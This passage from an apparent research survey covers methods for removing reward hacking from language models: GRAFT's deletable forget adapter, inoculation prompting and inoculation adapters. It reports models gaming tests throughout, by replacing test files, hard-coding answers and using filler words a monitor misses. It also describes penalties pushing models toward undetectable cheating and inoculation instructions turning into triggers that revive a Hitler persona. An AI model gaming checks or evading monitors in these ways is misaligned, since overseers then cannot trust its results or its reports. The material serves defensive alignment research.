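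The low final figure is only limited evidence that deletion removes the kinds of cheating the monitor could not detect. Those kinds never became common in GRAFT's training, even with both adapters on, so there was little for deletion to remove.

### The cheating generalises inside the module

Replacing a test file could be a narrow habit rather than a drive. To check, Ward and colleagues tried the Countdown models on two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCode, which they had modified to allow cheating. The table shows how often each model cheated. For methods other than GRAFT, the figures are sums of the separate kinds of cheating the team counted.

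| Training on Countdown | HumanEval | LeetCode |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| No intervention | 29.2% | 62.9% |
| Penalty for flagged cheating | 7.4% | 39.3% |
| Inoculation prompting | 6.0% | 24.8% |
| Preventative steering | 18.0% | 42.6% |
| Two adapters without routing, one deleted | 3.0% | 24.5% |
| GRAFT, both adapters on | 8.7% | 39.6% |
| GRAFT, forget adapter deleted | 1.2% | 9.9% |

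On LeetCode, the GRAFT model with both adapters on mostly cheated by writing the expected answers directly into its code. This is impossible on Countdown, so the model had generalised from one kind of cheating to another. Deleting the forget adapter still reduced the cheating rate to about the original model's level.

Emergent misalignment is dangerous because harmful training generalises, but here generalisation makes removal easier. Deleting a module that had learned only to replace test files would leave any other cheating in the rest of the network. If the module learns to cheat in general, deleting it can also remove kinds of cheating that nobody labelled.

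The generalisation was not very broad, however. The new problems came in almost the same two-file format as Countdown. With four of the five prompts that differed more from the training format, the model with both adapters on cheated about as often as the original. The cheating rate also varied greatly between the eight training runs, with a standard deviation of 15 points on LeetCode. The module seems to have learned something between a habit and a drive.

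### Small models and a monitor with a blind spot

Six smaller experiments tested the blind spot more directly. In one, a model with 135 million parameters answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" It earned 1 point for the right answer and 0.1 for each of the words "indeed", "actually", "exactly" and "quite". The monitor flagged the last three words but not "indeed". With no intervention, the model often used both "indeed" and "actually". With a penalty for flagged words, it consistently used "indeed".

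The other five environments rewarded behaviors such as flattery or copying a list instead of sorting it. Across all six, penalties and filtering mostly replaced detectable cheating with undetectable cheating. After deletion, GRAFT left less cheating than any other method, and it still improved the models at their tasks. In some environments, the model kept cheating in undetectable ways throughout training, so there was cheating for deletion to remove.

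These models were too weak for a separate anchor task to be much use, so Ward and colleagues used the same environment for the anchor, with the forget adapter off and a penalty for flagged cheating. This gave the retain adapter some opportunity to learn cheating that the monitor misses, although only a fifth of the answers were anchor answers. GRAFT also left less cheating than penalties did when the monitor caught as little as 10% of the cheating it could detect, but it often lowered task performance somewhat.

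### A larger model that would not cheat on request

Ward and colleagues also tried GRAFT on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, this time with supervised fine-tuning on transcripts of stronger models doing programming tasks. Half the transcripts contained cheating, and the team labelled a random fifth of the cheating transcripts. The rest made up about 44% of the unlabelled data.

The test used 99 new tasks and a prompt that told the model to pass by cheating. The GRAFT model never cheated. The original model and a model trained on perfectly filtered data each cheated on about 30% of the tasks, and a model with two adapters but no routing cheated on about 80%. The GRAFT model matched the one trained on perfectly filtered data in the share of tasks solved honestly.

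Each method had only one training run, and zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. The results without the prompt are unclear because nearly every method cheated on fewer than about 5% of tasks, and the version without routing solved more tasks honestly than GRAFT did.

If GRAFT had only kept the cheating out, the model should have cheated about 30% of the time when told to, like the model trained on filtered data, rather than 0%. It seems to have learned to resist cheating instead. This may be because the forget adapter pushed towards cheating even on honest transcripts, so the retain adapter had to learn to push the other way, and that push remained after the team deleted the forget adapter.

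Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, found a similar pattern with GRAFT on a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model. Their training data contained harmless-looking reward hacks that can cause emergent misalignment. They then asked general questions under prompts that requested, or nearly requested, the unwanted behaviour. The original model gave misaligned answers 12% of the time, a model trained with no defence 30%, and the GRAFT model 0.1%. This is the most direct evidence that routing can work against a broad drive. But the low rate could reflect learned resistance that a little more training might undo, so a relearning test is still needed.

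### Why does GRAFT remove cheating that the monitor missed?

Unflagged cheating earns full reward and updates both adapters, so it could have taught the retain adapter to cheat. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons why it mostly did not.

One possible explanation is that the model explores less. If it already earns full reward by replacing the test, it has little to gain from finding another way to cheat. This fits Countdown, where other kinds of cheating never became common. But this explanation cannot account for the 32-billion-parameter experiment, in which the training transcripts were fixed, or the small environments in which the model kept cheating undetectably.

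Another is inoculation, in which the forget adapter already makes unflagged cheating likely, so training has little left to change. When a model learns from a fixed example, the push on a token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the forget adapter raises p from 10% to 90%, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.1.

The last is absorption, in which the forget adapter takes most of any remaining push, as the module did in the invented example with Spanish stories.

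The evidence does not separate these two effects well. GRAFT outperformed inoculation with a fixed adapter in the 32-billion-parameter experiment, so that kind of inoculation cannot be the whole explanation. But GRAFT's forget adapter keeps learning during training, so it may inoculate better than a fixed one. In exploratory tests, gradient sizes did not separate clearly between the adapters, although they had in Shilov and colleagues' language experiment.

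A method that uses no labelled examples provides some support for absorption. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?* describes starting one adapter from a steering vector for cheating, then training without specifying where the gradients should go. This suppressed about 63% of the cheating, but an adapter that starts with a tendency to cheat should also inoculate the model, so absorption may not explain the whole effect.

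The shape of the adapters affects absorption too. Suppose both adapters are unrestricted changes to the same weight matrix, so that the layer computes

h = (W + Δ₁ + Δ₂)x

The gradient is then the same for both:

∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂ = (∂L/∂h) xᵀ

With high-rank LoRA adapters, every unflagged example changes the two adapters almost equally, whatever they have learned before, so neither can absorb much more than the other. GRAFT's adapters have their own hidden neurons, which can respond to different inputs, and they separated the behaviour better than LoRA adapters did. In GRAM, building the modules as LoRA adapters made little difference, perhaps because GRAM relied more on labels for the sorting.

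### Inoculation by prompt

Developers can also inoculate a model without adding a module. They train it on examples that include an instruction to show the unwanted behaviour, then leave the instruction out when they use the model. Two teams proposed this method independently in October 2025.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on programming answers that worked only for the test case in the question. When the training prompts asked for that kind of code, the model cheated less afterwards than one trained on the same answers without the request. With two of the four instructions they tried, it did better than before training, presumably because the cheating answers still taught it to follow instructions and write valid code.

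Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), also in a paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training data included the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" during training sharply reduced emergent misalignment from three datasets, including insecure code, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour.

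Tan and colleagues think that the instruction makes the training answers less surprising, so training changes the model less in general. In one test, an instruction that made sense only to a model that knew an invented fact worked only after they had taught the model that fact. Wichers and colleagues found that instructions which brought out more of the behaviour before training usually inoculated better, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. The fifth case fits this explanation less well, because the instructions inoculated the model even though none of them had made it cheat before training.

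*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation prompting cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3% in three 6.9-billion-parameter models, a larger reduction than placebo prompts produced. According to Africa and Holmes, Anthropic used the method to train Claude Opus 4.6.

But the deployed weights still learn from every bad example, and the instruction can become a trigger for the behaviour. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Hitler's biography. In the training format, the model called itself Hitler 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character." Most of the new models rarely or never called themselves Hitler without a system prompt, but almost always did when given the instruction again. The opposite instruction, "Never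 adopt any unexpected characters," also brought the persona back at substantial rates.

Such triggers can differ in meaning from the original instruction but seem to produce similar activations in the model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts closer to the training context in activation space recovered more of the suppressed behaviour.

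Training a model on its own answers may reduce the problem, because the instruction already explains those answers well. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. When they restored the original instruction, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers about 12% of the time after training on its own answers and 22% after training on another model's. In a similar test with a longer instruction, training on its own answers did not help Qwen3-32B.

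Africa and Holmes taught a frozen model a new token that stood for the unwanted behaviour, used it as the inoculation prompt, and deleted it before deployment so that no one could type it. A Qwen model trained this way on reckless sports advice gave misaligned answers 0.1% of the time when given the usual English instruction, compared with 32% for one inoculated with that instruction. The token confined the drive in behaviour but did not remove it from the weights. When they used the weights to search for a prompt that would bring the behaviour back, the search worked nearly as well on Gemma as after ordinary inoculation and about half as well on OLMo, but failed on Qwen.

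### Inoculation by adapter

An inoculation adapter puts the unwanted behaviour in weights that the developer later discards. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) first train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted behaviour alone. They then freeze this adapter and keep it attached while they train a second one on the real task, with data that shows both wanted and unwanted behaviour. After training, they keep only the second adapter.

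Inoculation adapters work for behaviours that no prompt can bring out. In one experiment, the training answers were in French, but encoded in a cipher that the model could not write on request. The aim was to teach the model to answer in French without teaching it the cipher. With an inoculation adapter, the model learned to answer in ordinary French, which never appeared in the training data, and did not reliably learn the cipher. Inoculation prompting did not prevent the model from learning the cipher.

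The adapter has to contain the right behaviour. A random adapter of the same size did almost nothing, and an adapter for an unrelated behaviour helped much less. But an adapter for the right behaviour suppressed it about as well when trained on examples unrelated to the task as when trained on matching examples.

Riché and colleagues also searched for prompts that might bring the behaviour back. In three setups where inoculation prompting left strong triggers, they found no new triggers after using the basic inoculation adapter. An automated search also found none, though they call this weak evidence. This is plausibly because the second adapter learned its task alongside weights that no longer exist, and no prompt can restore them.

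The basic adapter suppressed more of the wanted behaviour than inoculation prompting did, on average over nine setups. Versions that learn when to apply the adapter kept more of the wanted behaviour, but some left weak triggers. The confidence intervals are wide, so the size of any advantage over prompting is uncertain.

An inoculation adapter is simpler than GRAFT but requires examples of the unwanted behaviour before the main training starts. GRAFT's forget adapter can learn new ways to cheat as the model discovers them, provided the monitor catches enough of them. Inoculation prompting needs neither a monitor nor a module during training, and it sometimes works as well as GRAFT. When Ward and colleagues changed Countdown so that only half the prompts allowed cheating, inoculation prompting did about as well as GRAFT at both solving problems and avoiding cheating.

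### What leaves with the module, and what stays behind

Honest answers update both of GRAFT's adapters, so the forget adapter can learn part of a useful skill, which is then lost when the developer deletes that adapter. The anchor environment is meant to prevent this. When Ward and colleagues left it out of the six small experiments, performance on the task fell almost to zero in two of them and below the original model's in a third. Leaving it out made little difference on Countdown. A real developer may struggle to find a suitable anchor task in which cheating is impossible.

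Africa and Holmes show how large the loss can be. They trained models on programming answers that hard-coded the expected result, and compared GRAFT with a version of inoculation prompting that mixes in clean examples. On Gemma, GRAFT reduced hard-coding to 2.3%, compared with 5.3% for inoculation, but the model wrote correct code 32% of the time with GRAFT and 67% with inoculation. On OLMo, the rates of correct code were 50% and 60%. The Qwen run failed, and the model wrote almost no correct code.

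Routing whole examples doesn't separate good and bad behaviour that appear in the same answer. A cheating program still contains valid Python, so routing it to the forget adapter trains that adapter on both the cheating and the coding skill. An inoculation prompt can describe only the cheating, which may be why it preserved more of the skill.

Removing a bad tendency also doesn't teach a model a good one. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* makes this point about models that agree with users' false claims. These models need to learn to reject the claim and give the right answer, and inoculation rarely taught them to. GRAFT also helped little in Africa and Holmes's test on OLMo, where the model affirmed 14.2% of wrong answers with GRAFT and 14.9% with no defence. The low rate with no defence suggests that training had added little sycophancy for either method to remove.

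In reinforcement learning, GRAFT can also leave a model with no honest answers to learn from. Ward and colleagues altered their sorting task so that the model could no longer easily tell when copying the list would be rewarded. The model tried copying on every prompt and never learned to sort. GRAFT could not correct this because it does not change the reward, whereas a penalty for flagged copying helped slightly.

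Containment fails most seriously when the model cheats in ways the module does not cover. In one of the small environments, the model added three-digit numbers and earned extra reward for the same four filler words. Before training, it cheated in 14.7% of its answers, and the monitor would have missed the cheating in only 2.8% of all answers. When Ward and colleagues swapped the words that the monitor could and could not detect, the model trained with GRAFT cheated about 60% of the time even after they deleted the forget adapter. After the swap, the monitor missed most of the early cheating, so the forget adapter probably had too few flagged examples to specialise before the retain adapter also learned to cheat.
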